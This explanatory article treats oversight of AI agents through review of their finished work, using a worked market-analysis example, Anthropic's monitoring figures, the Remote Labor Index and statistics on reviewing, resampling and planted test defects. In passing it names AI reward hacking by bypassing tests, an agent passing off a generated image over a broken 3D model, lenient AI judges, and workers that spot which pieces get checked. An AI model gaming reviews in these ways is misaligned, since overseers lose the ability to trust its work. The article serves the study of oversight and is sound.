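# Overseeing AI work by approving finished outputs

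## What it means to oversee work by approving it

Output review means examining a finished piece of work and deciding whether to accept it, reject it or send it back. Editors do this with manuscripts and building inspectors with houses. It is now also a common way to oversee AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent can work for hours with nobody watching and then hand over a document, a design or software. Someone then has to decide whether to approve it, and their review can be anything from a real check to a formality.

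Suppose the owner of a company that makes bicycle lights is thinking of selling them in Poland and asks an AI agent for a market analysis. She writes two paragraphs about what she needs and goes to a meeting. Two hours later she has forty pages on market size, competitors and prices, with a forecast and a recommendation to go ahead. She must accept or reject the analysis in perhaps half an hour.

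The owner is the principal, the person or organisation that the work is for and that may accept or reject it. She commissioned the analysis, meaning that she stated what she wanted, left the worker to do it, and now judges only the result. Direct supervision would have meant watching which sources the agent opened and stopping it when it mistook a 2019 figure for a current one. If she initials the analysis and attaches it to a loan application, that is sign-off, a recorded approval by which someone takes responsibility for the work. Sign-off doesn't require output review. She could initial the first page without reading the other thirty-nine, and the bank couldn't tell from her initials whether she had read them.

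### Judging the work and judging how it came about

In 2025, in the fifth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished output-focused from process-focused evaluation. Evaluation is output-focused to the extent that the evaluator examines the work itself, and process-focused to the extent that the evaluator examines the process that produced it, including how the work was made and what kind of worker made it. In Carlsmith's example, a group of professors writes a string theory textbook, and someone wants to know whether it is broadly accurate and up to date. A reader who knows no physics can judge little from the textbook itself, but can find out who the professors are and whether they work on string theory, and often that is enough.

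For the market analysis, O is the forty pages. X must be more specific than "good", which is too vague to check. X might be that the figures match their sources, or that the recommendation follows from the figures, and an analysis can easily have one of these properties without the other. The owner can use an output-focused check, such as looking up five of the figures and redoing the forecast's arithmetic. Or she can use a process-focused check, such as asking how this agent did on earlier analyses that she checked, and whether its log shows that it ever opened the Polish statistics it cites. Reading the log isn't direct supervision, because by then it is too late to steer the work.

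Carlsmith argues that most real evaluation mixes the two, and will still do so when the worker is an AI. The mixture is easy to overlook. When the owner accepts an analysis from an employee of ten years after reading only the summary, she relies almost entirely on what she knows about the employee. Similarly, researchers reading a colleague's paper often have good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to produce good research. Carlsmith worries that this kind of evidence may be harder to get with AIs. He is writing about AI systems that do safety research, which is much harder to judge than a market for bicycle lights, but the point seems to apply here too. An owner who reads the agent's forty pages exactly as she would read the employee's has less evidence than she had with the employee, and she can't tell that from the pages themselves.

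In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) call approving AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research and development, and that work on it stop if those people can't explain it without help from an AI. Their claim looks too strong for approval in general, because a reader who can't follow string theory may still have excellent grounds for trusting the textbook. But those grounds all come from evidence about the process that produced the textbook, and Bodkin and colleagues are writing about AI companies, where the worker is a new model with a short record and a known tendency to cut corners. A principal who knows so little about the process and doesn't understand the output has hardly anything to base a verdict on.

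### What an approval is for

Approval can serve four purposes, and people who argue about whether it works often have different ones in mind. The obvious purpose is to stop bad work from going further.

An approval process can also correct the worker. The owner sends the analysis back with a note that the competitor prices leave out sales tax, and the next version includes it. A developer can take this much further with AI by training a system directly on evaluators' verdicts. Carlsmith notes that even without such training, people who can tell good work from bad can improve a system by trial and error. Training on verdicts is risky because it rewards whatever wins approval. His list of failures includes reward hacking, where an AI gets a good evaluation by cheating, for instance by bypassing the tests meant to check its code.

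Checking work also teaches the principal about the worker. If the owner has checked ten analyses properly and found them sound, she has some reason to check the eleventh less closely. She has no such reason if she approved the ten without checking them, although her records would look identical. Finally, approval establishes who is responsible for the work. Once she has signed, the bank knows whom to ask about the forecast, and in some professions a signature brings legal duties.

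An approval may do one of these jobs well and another not at all. An owner who carefully checks every tenth analysis could learn a lot about her agent, but the other nine are released unread. Rejecting a piece without comments stops it but corrects nothing. Signing unread work still establishes who is responsible for it, which may be why organisations value signatures so much.

People who ask for "meaningful" oversight want more than for someone to be responsible for the work. Policy documents use the phrase freely, but Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed writing on the subject and found the key terms inconsistent and often undefined. For approval of finished work, a workable definition has three parts. The verdict must depend on the quality of the work, so that a bad analysis is more likely to be sent back than a good one (the next section puts this in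 terms of probability). The principal must be able to refuse the work, and any refusal must come before the work causes harm.

Manheim and Homewood set out conditions close to these tests. They call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and say that a person overseeing a system in real time must be able to step in before its decisions cause problems. They also describe automated systems whose designers include a human just to satisfy a requirement, without building the systems to act on that person's judgement.

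The owner could fail any of these tests without noticing. If she reads only the executive summary, which would sound just as confident if the analysis were bad, her verdict doesn't depend on the quality of the work. If the bank's deadline is tonight and she has no other analysis to send, she has no practical way to refuse this one. Her review can be in time to prevent harm from using the analysis, since forty pages do no damage until somebody acts on them, but it is always too late to prevent harm the agent did while producing it. For example, if the agent emailed three Polish distributors to ask about their margins and told them about the planned launch, they would still know about the launch after she rejected the document.

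There is some disagreement about whether a check at this point counts as oversight. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for what people do before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for policy-level supervision and review after the fact. Approval of finished work doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the work is over but its use hasn't begun. They discuss a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can describe the inspector as standing outside the line and removing its mistakes, or as part of a larger system that keeps defective goods from customers. They leave the choice to management, as long as management says how the supervision works and what it is meant to achieve. For the bicycle-light company, the second description is probably more useful because it focuses on what reaches the bank.

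### How common the arrangement is

Companies were already handing whole tasks to AI in 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported Anthropic's analysis of how businesses used Claude, its AI system, through its programming interface. About 77% of that usage (not 77% of companies) followed patterns of automation, often "full task delegation", rather than collaboration. The figure doesn't show what businesses did with the results, some of which may have gone straight into another program without anyone approving them.

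In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its AI research and development that AI performs, how well people can oversee the agents, and where its computing power goes. To measure the share of work, it uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 2 the AI assists while a person mostly drives and reviews everything. At level 3 it "collaborates" by doing large chunks under close direction, while the person still makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. At level 4 the AI "leads", which means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while the human "supervises, course-corrects,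 and approves outputs".

As of August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels, so Claude largely produced the estimate of how much work it leads.

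The 26% covers more than commissioned work, because the definition of level 4 combines supervising, correcting and approving. It includes both someone who checks on an agent every ten minutes and someone who comes back after lunch. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition also doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. Still, the step from level 3 to level 4 is roughly where a person stops directing the work and starts judging it, and a quarter of the work at Anthropic made that step in six months.

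Anthropic's monitoring figures, relayed by IT之家, suggest that people see only a small part of its agents' activity as it happens. In August 2026 the agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags some 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so the figures have little bearing on whether anyone notices a weak piece of analysis.

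### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how often commissioned AI work is good enough to accept. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real projects for it, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do it, and the work that a paid professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's work passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work". The automation rate is the share of projects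 that pass.

The team first tried detailed checklists for each project but abandoned them because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators instead make one overall judgement and justify it in writing. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judgement than it seems, because when only 2.5% of deliverables pass, two evaluators who each passed that share at random would agree about 95% of the time.

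The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) adds that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that the rate would be 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the rest. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 passes out of the full 240, so the evaluators presumably finished the test later. In November Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, against about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic comparisons reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Part of the rise comes from the setup, which the Center improved for the July results. A second AI agent now reviews each deliverable like a demanding client and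 sends it back for revision before any human evaluator opens it.

The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge for the final verdict. It tuned the judge on older models until the judge's pass rate matched the human one, at about 3%. On newer models, the judge passed far too many deliverables. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and photorealistic pictures of it. The 3D model was malformed, and GPT-5.5 had made the attractive picture with an image generator. To catch this, a reviewer has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry. The Center explains that an AI judge won't do this if it can't reliably operate the software.

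A pass on the index means that an imagined reasonable client would accept the work, but actual principals may want something else. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2, tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

The index also covers work that suits output review unusually well. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client, that take time to show results (such as search engine optimisation), or that evaluators can't easily inspect in a browser (such as back-end software). A market forecast has at least the second of these problems. The evaluators could also always compare the agent's work with a professional's version of the same job. The owner of the bicycle-light company has only the agent's forty pages, because she hasn't paid anyone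 else to write the analysis.

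## How much an approval tells the principal

An approval is informative if the reviewer would have been less likely to approve the work had it been defective. A rubber stamp is an approval that the reviewer gives about as readily to defective work as to sound work. Most reviewers fall somewhere in between, depending on their detection rate (the share of defective pieces they reject) and their false rejection rate (the share of sound pieces they reject).

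Suppose the owner of the bicycle-light company now orders market analyses for many countries, and 20% of them are defective, meaning she would refuse them if she knew all their flaws. She can hire a careful reviewer, who rejects 60% of the defective analyses and 10% of the sound ones, or a hurried reviewer, who rejects 5% and 1%. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### From error rates to approved work

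If 20 of 100 analyses are defective, the careful reviewer rejects 12 of them and misses 8. The same reviewer approves 72 of the 80 sound analyses, so 8 of the 80 approved analyses, or 10%, are defective. The hurried reviewer misses 19 of the 20 defective analyses and approves 79.2 of the sound ones on average, so 19 of 98.2 approved analyses, or 19.3%, are defective. With no review, 20% would be defective.

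This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If d is the defect rate, t the detection rate and f the false rejection rate, then:

defective share of approved work = d(1 − t) / [d(1 − t) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

The measure is the defective work that gets through as a share of all the work that gets through. In factory inspection, this share is called average outgoing quality, and *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* defines it the same way.

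The rule is easier to use with odds. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that an approval multiplies the odds that the work is sound by the reviewer's likelihood ratio, a fixed number equal to (1 − f)/(1 − t). The odds start at 4 to 1. The careful reviewer's ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so an approval raises them to 9 to 1. The hurried reviewer's ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so an approval barely changes them. A reviewer with a ratio of exactly 1 is a perfect rubber stamp, whose approval leaves the odds unchanged.

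The ratio depends much more on the defects a reviewer misses than on the sound work they reject. If the careful reviewer stopped rejecting sound analyses, the ratio would rise only from 2.25 to 2.5, but it would double if they caught 80% of defects instead of 60%. The owner's prior knowledge of the agent still matters after the review. The careful reviewer's approval leaves a 2% chance of a defect if the agent gets 5% of its analyses wrong, and a 31% chance if it gets half of them wrong.

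The 60% must be the reviewer's detection rate for the defects that this particular worker produces. A reviewer who has been excellent at catching human analysts' mistakes may be much worse at catching an agent's.

### What a review is worth

Suppose the owner gains 1 from using a sound analysis, loses 4 from using a defective one, and neither gains nor loses from rejecting one. If she accepts all 100, she gains 80 and loses 80, for a net of 0. With the careful reviewer, she gains 72 and loses 32, a net gain of 0.40 per analysis. With the hurried reviewer, she gains 79.2 and loses 76, a net gain of 0.03 per analysis. These figures don't include the cost of reviewing.

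The careful reviewer's 0.40 comes entirely from the 20 rejected analyses. Rejecting the 12 defective ones saved 48, and rejecting the 8 sound ones lost 8. She would have used the other 80 anyway.

Review is therefore worth something only if it can change the principal's decision, and that depends on the stakes as well as the reviewer's skill. If the loss from a defective analysis were only 0.5, using the careful reviewer's rejected pile of 12 defective and 8 sound analyses would gain 8 and lose 6, so she should use them despite the rejections. If the loss were 10, she shouldn't use even the approved pile, which would gain 72 and lose 80. The careful reviewer can help her only when the loss is between about 0.67 and 9, and the hurried reviewer only when it is between 0.8 and about 4.2. If the loss were 5 instead of 4, a hurried approval would give her no reason to use an analysis, while careful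 review would still be worth 0.32 per analysis reviewed.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved a general version in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* and checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. They showed that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from hearing their opinion and then doing what one would have done without it. They applied this to the opinions of five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays, alongside an AI classifier's predictions. When both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the opinions that most improved the predictions also tended to be the most valuable. They then kept the radiologists' answers the same but changed the rewards so that treating a patient required a probability of disease above five in six. Only 7 of the 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition had any value under these rewards.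 Even in the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, about 97% of the opinions would not have changed the decision. These values were computed from estimated probabilities and hypothetical rewards, not from what happened to patients, but that seems good enough for a point about decisions.

Information can't have negative value for someone who uses it optimally because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, they can always ignore it. But an owner who obeys every verdict can end up worse off. At a loss of 0.5, she would earn 0.68 per analysis by obeying the careful reviewer and 0.70 by accepting everything. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments, in which the AI reviewer with the highest detection rate also rejected 35% of the correct answers and brought no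 significant gain in accuracy.

Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on its cost. If a gain of 1 is worth $100, careful review adds $40 per analysis, so it pays only if the reviewer's time costs less than that. The hurried review adds about $3, so a two-minute glance might pay for itself even though it provides almost no evidence.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long a person should spend checking an AI's drafts. In the model, each draft has at most one defect that matters, and the chance of finding it rises with checking time, but with diminishing returns. If it takes five minutes on average to find a defect that is there, ten minutes to repair it and ten hours to clean up after one that escapes, checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that level, a better AI doesn't reduce the share of drafts that get through with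 a defect, because the person should respond by checking less, which exactly cancels the improvement. This result depends on the assumed detection curve, and Lijo finds that the exact cancellation fails under some others.

In this model, checking too little because one trusts the AI too much wastes a lot of time. Someone who thinks the error rate is a tenth of the true rate saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once escaped errors are counted, if the true rate is above 8.5%. Someone who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

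### Sending rejected work back

So far each analysis has had one review. But a rejected piece often comes back, and with an AI worker resubmitting costs almost nothing.

Suppose the agent sends a defective analysis back unchanged and each review is independent of the last. The careful reviewer rejects it with probability 0.6, so the analysis fails three times in a row with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, and passes within three tries 78% of the time. If the company treats all its rejected analyses this way, 16.4% of the approved work is defective instead of 10%, and the value of review falls from 0.40 to 0.17. A reviewer who remembers the mistake will reject the analysis again. The risk is greatest when each submission goes to a different person, or to an AI reviewer with no record of the earlier verdict.

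According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), if the agent instead writes each new analysis from scratch, and the attempts are independent and alike, the chance that the first accepted one is wrong equals the chance that an attempt is both wrong and accepted, divided by the chance that it is accepted. For the careful reviewer this is 0.08/0.80, the same 10% as before, however many attempts it takes. But attempts at the same task are rarely independent. If the defect rate is 20% because the agent always fails on one country in five, retrying until something passes produces a defective analysis for each of those countries, so 20% of the accepted work is defective.

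A principal can also make approval stricter by repeating the review. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a single acceptance is weak evidence when a false answer can pass. It distinguishes between checking one answer several times and taking the majority verdict, and drawing new answers until one passes. The table compares the rules when the reviews are independent.

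| Rule | Defective pieces approved | Sound pieces approved | Defective share of approved work | Value per piece, before review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| One hurried review | 95% | 99% | 19.3% | 0.03 |
| One careful review | 40% | 90% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Up to three careful reviews, one approval is enough | 78.4% | 99.9% | 16.4% | 0.17 |
| Three careful reviews, majority decides | 35.2% | 97.2% | 8.3% | 0.50 |
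| Three careful reviews, all must approve | 6.4% | 72.9% | 2.1% | 0.53 |

If all three must approve, the likelihood ratios multiply, and 2.25 becomes about 11.4. This rule also rejects more than a quarter of the sound work. The gain of another 0.13 per piece may not justify up to two more reviews. Reviewers who overlook the same things will do worse than the table shows.

In factory inspection, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) let a supplier resubmit a rejected batch only after re-examining every unit and removing or correcting the defective ones. For an agent's work, the equivalent would be showing the next reviewer a note of what changed since the last rejection and the number of earlier tries.

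### Approving a batch from a sample

Sometimes there is too much work to review every piece. Say the agent also writes 5,000 product listings for online shops, and the owner has a day to approve them. She can read a random sample and accept or reject the whole batch based on what she finds.

Manufacturers call this acceptance sampling, a method popularised by the statisticians Harold Dodge and Harry Romig. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute, traces its early use to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested could have been disastrous in battle. NIST stresses that the method is for deciding whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not for estimating its quality.

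If 2% of the listings are defective, the probability that 149 random listings are all sound is 0.98 to the power of 149, or just under 5%. So an owner who reads 149 random listings has a 95% chance of seeing at least one defective listing. The size of the batch hardly matters, so 149 would also be enough for five million listings.

If she finds no defect in the sample, she can say with 95% confidence that less than 2% of the batch is defective, because a batch with 2% or more defective would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time. In general, if all n pieces in a sample are clean, the upper limit on the defect rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. By the rule, a surgeon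 with 60 such operations can't exclude a complication rate of 5%.

The 3/n figure is an upper limit on the failure rate and a poor estimate of it. An agent with no failures in 30 pieces has a limit of 10%, which makes it look worse than an agent known to fail 5% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such cautious figures in further decisions can backfire, and recommends starting from an honest estimate based on everything one knows and updating it.

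The rule also assumes that the checker misses nothing. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers who meet a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If the owner finds only 60% of defects and raises no false alarms, the limit after 149 clean listings is 3.3% instead of 2%. If she finds only 5% of defects, the limit is about 40%.

A sampling rule can also reject good batches. If the owner rejects any batch in which she finds a defect, she will reject a batch with only 0.5% defective listings about half the time. For this reason, sampling plans often use a larger sample and tolerate a few defects.

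The sample must be random, and nobody with an interest in the result should be able to redraw it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the example of a 10% sample from 1,000 items, 10 of which are bad. The sample misses all the bad items about 35% of the time. If the supplier can secretly draw up to five samples and present a favourable one, that chance rises to 88%. The same arithmetic applies to resubmitting a rejected analysis.

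Even a perfectly random sample is little help against rare disasters. Suppose one listing in 10,000 contains a false safety claim that would cost the owner 10,000. On average such claims cost her 1 per listing, which wipes out the gain from a sound one. A sample of 149 has only a 1.5% chance of including such a listing, and she would need about 30,000 clean listings to be confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. The 1989 edition of the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* describes its plans as unsuitable when defects occur at a few per million. The 1963 edition allowed the inspecting authority to demand that every unit be checked for critical defects, meaning those likely to endanger users. The owner could likewise check every listing by searching all 5,000 for safety claims and reading only those passages.

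A clean sample also reveals little about a worker that has changed since. The 1989 edition assumes a series of batches produced under essentially the same conditions. It calls for tighter inspection when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail on first submission, and a return to normal inspection after five in a row pass. These rules work when quality changes gradually, but they take effect only after bad batches have arrived. An AI agent can change suddenly when its developer releases a new model or its owner gives it a different kind of task. Lijo calculates that she would have to check 352 drafts and find no defects to show with 95% confidence that an agent's defect rate is below 0.85%, the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile. With a new model, she would have to start counting again. A clean sample is also no guide to the unchecked work if the worker can tell which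 pieces someone will check.

### Measuring a reviewer

Knowing that the careful reviewer approves 80% of the analyses doesn't let the owner work out either of the reviewer's rates. A perfect reviewer would also approve 80%, rejecting only the 20 defective analyses, and so would someone who rejected every fifth analysis without opening it. Of the work each approves, 10% is defective for the careful reviewer, none for the perfect reviewer and 20% for the person who doesn't open the analyses.

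By following up on approved work for a year, the owner may learn that 10% of the analyses she approved were wrong, but she won't learn how many good ones she rejected. In an example from *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026), AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. Because the experts haven't read the other 800, the AI reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers. Agreement among the AI reviewers doesn't establish the true figure, since they may share the same mistakes. But if the experts read a random 192 of those 800 papers, they can estimate the share of all submissions that were acceptable but missed, to within five percentage points.

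The owner could do the same by having someone very thorough re-examine random samples from both piles. If 10% of the approved analyses and 60% of the rejected ones turned out to be defective, then of every 100 analyses submitted, 8 would be defective but approved and 12 would be defective and rejected. She could then calculate that the defect rate is 20%, the detection rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the false rejection rate is 8/80, or 10%.

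It takes less work to plant pieces whose quality the principal already knows. For example, she takes an analysis that she has checked thoroughly, replaces the current market size with the 2019 figure, and adds it to the reviewer's pile along with other analyses that she has checked as thoroughly but not altered. The share of altered analyses that the reviewer rejects estimates the detection rate, and the share of unaltered ones that the reviewer rejects estimates the false rejection rate. She needs both rates, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted defect. The reviewer mustn't know which pieces are tests, and the principal has to remove the altered ones afterwards.

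Planting twenty defects is enough to show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. If the reviewer misses all twenty, their detection rate is below 14% with 95% confidence. Estimating the rate precisely takes many more defects. A reviewer who catches 30 out of 50 could have a true detection rate from about 45% to 74%.

The pieces that the owner counts as sound must actually be sound. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers seemed to reject 10.6% of correct programs, but many of the rejected programs turned out to be defective, and the rate fell to 3.7% once the labels were corrected.

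A harder problem is that planted defects may be easier to catch than the worker's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in software. The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, but the total number of those is unknown, so the share they found can't be calculated.

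Ghanem proposes measuring the gap directly, by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own flaws by the miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If the careful reviewer misses 40% of planted defects but 60% of the agent's own, the ratio is 1.5, and 14.3% of the approved analyses are defective rather than the 10% implied by the miss rate on planted defects. Most of the work is finding enough of the agent's own flaws by other means. Ghanem would repeat the measurement whenever the agent's or reviewer's model changes, and would keep the test pieces secret and replace them regularly, since anyone who learns what they look like can prepare for them.

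## Commissioning compared with direct supervision

So far, the reviewer has seen each piece of work only after it was finished. The owner of the bicycle-light company could instead watch her agent and correct it as it works, or combine the two methods. Managers have long faced the same choice with human workers.

### Controlling behaviour or results

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, described a parts distribution business in which 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. Storing the items and filling customers' orders took about 1,400 people, about 150 of them managers. The purchasing department could be so small because it judged offers and finished goods. Its buyers asked three or four manufacturers for a price, considered how reliable each had been, and did not need to know how a factory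 made the part. The warehouse foremen had no equally easy way to tell whether someone had done a job well, so they watched people work.

Ouchi's explanation depends on whether an organisation can measure results and whether it knows which steps produce them.

| | Right steps known | Right steps unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Results measurable** | Control either one (Apollo programme) | Control results (fashion boutique) |
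| **Results hard to measure** | Control behaviour (tin-can plant) | Choose people carefully and rely on shared values (research laboratory) |

A tin-can plant can supervise the work instead of inspecting the cans, because if every machine and worker does the right thing, the cans will be good. A boutique cannot write rules for how its buyers should choose dresses, but it can count their sales and markdowns. The Apollo moon programme could have used either method, since everyone would know whether the capsule came back. It had hundreds of ground controllers follow every step because even one failure would have been unacceptable. A research laboratory may wait decades to learn what a discovery was worth, so it hires people whose long training has taught them what good research is.

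The market analysis doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The owner can read the forty pages tonight, but she won't learn for a year or two whether the lights sell in Poland, which is the result she cares about. The boutique judges its buyers by sales, while an owner who approves a forecast by reading it is judging a finished product before its results are known. *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, which is about software projects, proposes that the kind of control people use depends partly on their knowledge of the task. If the owner knows nothing about Polish retail, watching the agent may tell her very little, even if an expert would spot its mistakes at once.

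Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, added cost and risk to the comparison. Results depend partly on luck, so a worker whose pay depends on them carries some of the employer's risk and will usually want more money for it. She tested the theory on 54 small shops in a California shopping centre, treating salaries as control of behaviour and sales commissions as control of results. Shops where selling took a lot of personal service, which is hard to reduce to rules, were more likely to pay commission. Closely supervised shops more often paid salaries, as did small chains, for which commissions are expensive to administer. The riskiness of the business mattered least. Together the four factors correctly predicted how 45 of the shops paid, while guessing "salary" every time would have got 33 right. The results don't show whether the managers chose well.

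An owner doesn't have to pay an AI agent extra for bearing risk, so one of the costs Eisenhardt identifies disappears. The owner bears all the risk herself, whether she approves finished outputs or supervises the work directly.

### When extra information is worth having

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a principal should use more than the result. In his model, an agent chooses how much effort *a* to make, and effort and luck together produce a result *x*. The principal sees *x* but not *a*, and pays the agent accordingly. She may also see a second signal *y*, such as a supervisor's report. The signal is useless exactly when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two factors:

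f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Effort appears only in the second factor, next to *x*, so once the principal knows the result, learning *y* wouldn't change her estimate of the effort. In every other case, *y* gives her information about the agent's conduct that the result doesn't, and some contract that uses *y* makes both of them better off. Economists call this the informativeness principle. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs. If the machine breaks down, it is worth finding out whether the broken part was one he looked after.

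The principle covers very noisy signals, and Holmstrom remarks that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides. But the principle assumes the signal is free and doesn't show how much it is worth. The proof also relies on a mathematical shortcut for finding the agent's best choice, though Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) gave a condition that works without it. More importantly here, Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the agent doesn't mind risk, because the principal can make the agent's pay depend fully on the result.

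An AI agent has no pay to adjust, so only the statistical half of the principle carries over. A fact about how the agent worked helps the owner if, among analyses that look equally good on the page, it is more common for sound ones than for defective ones. The analyses that the careful reviewer approved had 9 to 1 odds of being sound. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened the official Polish statistics for 95% of the sound ones and 50% of the defective ones. If the agent opened them for an approved analysis, the odds that it is sound rise to about 17 to 1. If not, the odds fall to 0.9 to 1, making the analysis more likely defective than sound, so it seems well worth spending a minute to check the log.

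### The case for supervising the process

In Ought's essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun made a general argument for building process-based AI systems. Ought was then building Elicit, an AI research assistant. In a process-based system, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning at each step, whereas developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole for its final results. Much of the argument also applies to a principal deciding how to oversee a single job.

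The argument starts from the fact that for many important tasks, such as policy decisions and forecasts over decades, nobody can observe the results in time to learn from them. People can still trust such work if they understand how its parts fit together. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan. The argument seems right and fits the owner's forecast well.

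This only helps if someone can split the task into short steps that make sense on their own, which Ought considers the fundamental problem. Its example is a literature review on iron supplements, in which the reviewer clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards those that are irrelevant or badly designed, and combines the rest. That works because researchers largely agree on what a good review involves. The boutique's buyers have no agreed list of steps, and if a supervisor insisted on one, they might follow it correctly and still choose bad dresses.

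Ought's safety argument is based on the danger of reward hacking, where a capable enough system optimised for a measure of results will eventually cheat if that is easier than doing well. Ought argues that people may avoid this if they understand what every component does and why it is there. But somebody still has to judge the steps, and an AI could learn to produce steps that merely look sensible. The protection therefore depends on the steps being small and clear enough for people to judge well.

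Finally, Ought argues that the choice is hard to reverse, because once developers tune all the parts of a system towards one overall score, the parts stop making sense separately. Since nobody knew in 2022 which approach would win, Ought concluded that people should develop process-based methods before they needed them. It concedes that by any single measure "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", which had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. An organisation that insists on steps it can follow may therefore get worse results.

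Direct supervision is also slow. If an agent's two-hour job stops forty times for approval and the owner takes ten minutes on average to respond, the job takes more than eight and a half hours.

Direct supervision can also confine the worker to methods that the principal understands. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable physics argument. The person in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up a large range of things the AI could do. Judging only the result avoids this restriction if someone can test the accelerator at an acceptable cost.

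### Watching can make the worker conform

Observing work may also change it. In *The wrong kind of transparency*, Prat (2005) studied experts who care about their reputations, and distinguished information about an expert's actions from information about their consequences. When the principal can see the actions, the expert has a reason to ignore useful private evidence and do what people would expect an able expert to do. This makes the decisions worse and the expert's ability harder to judge.

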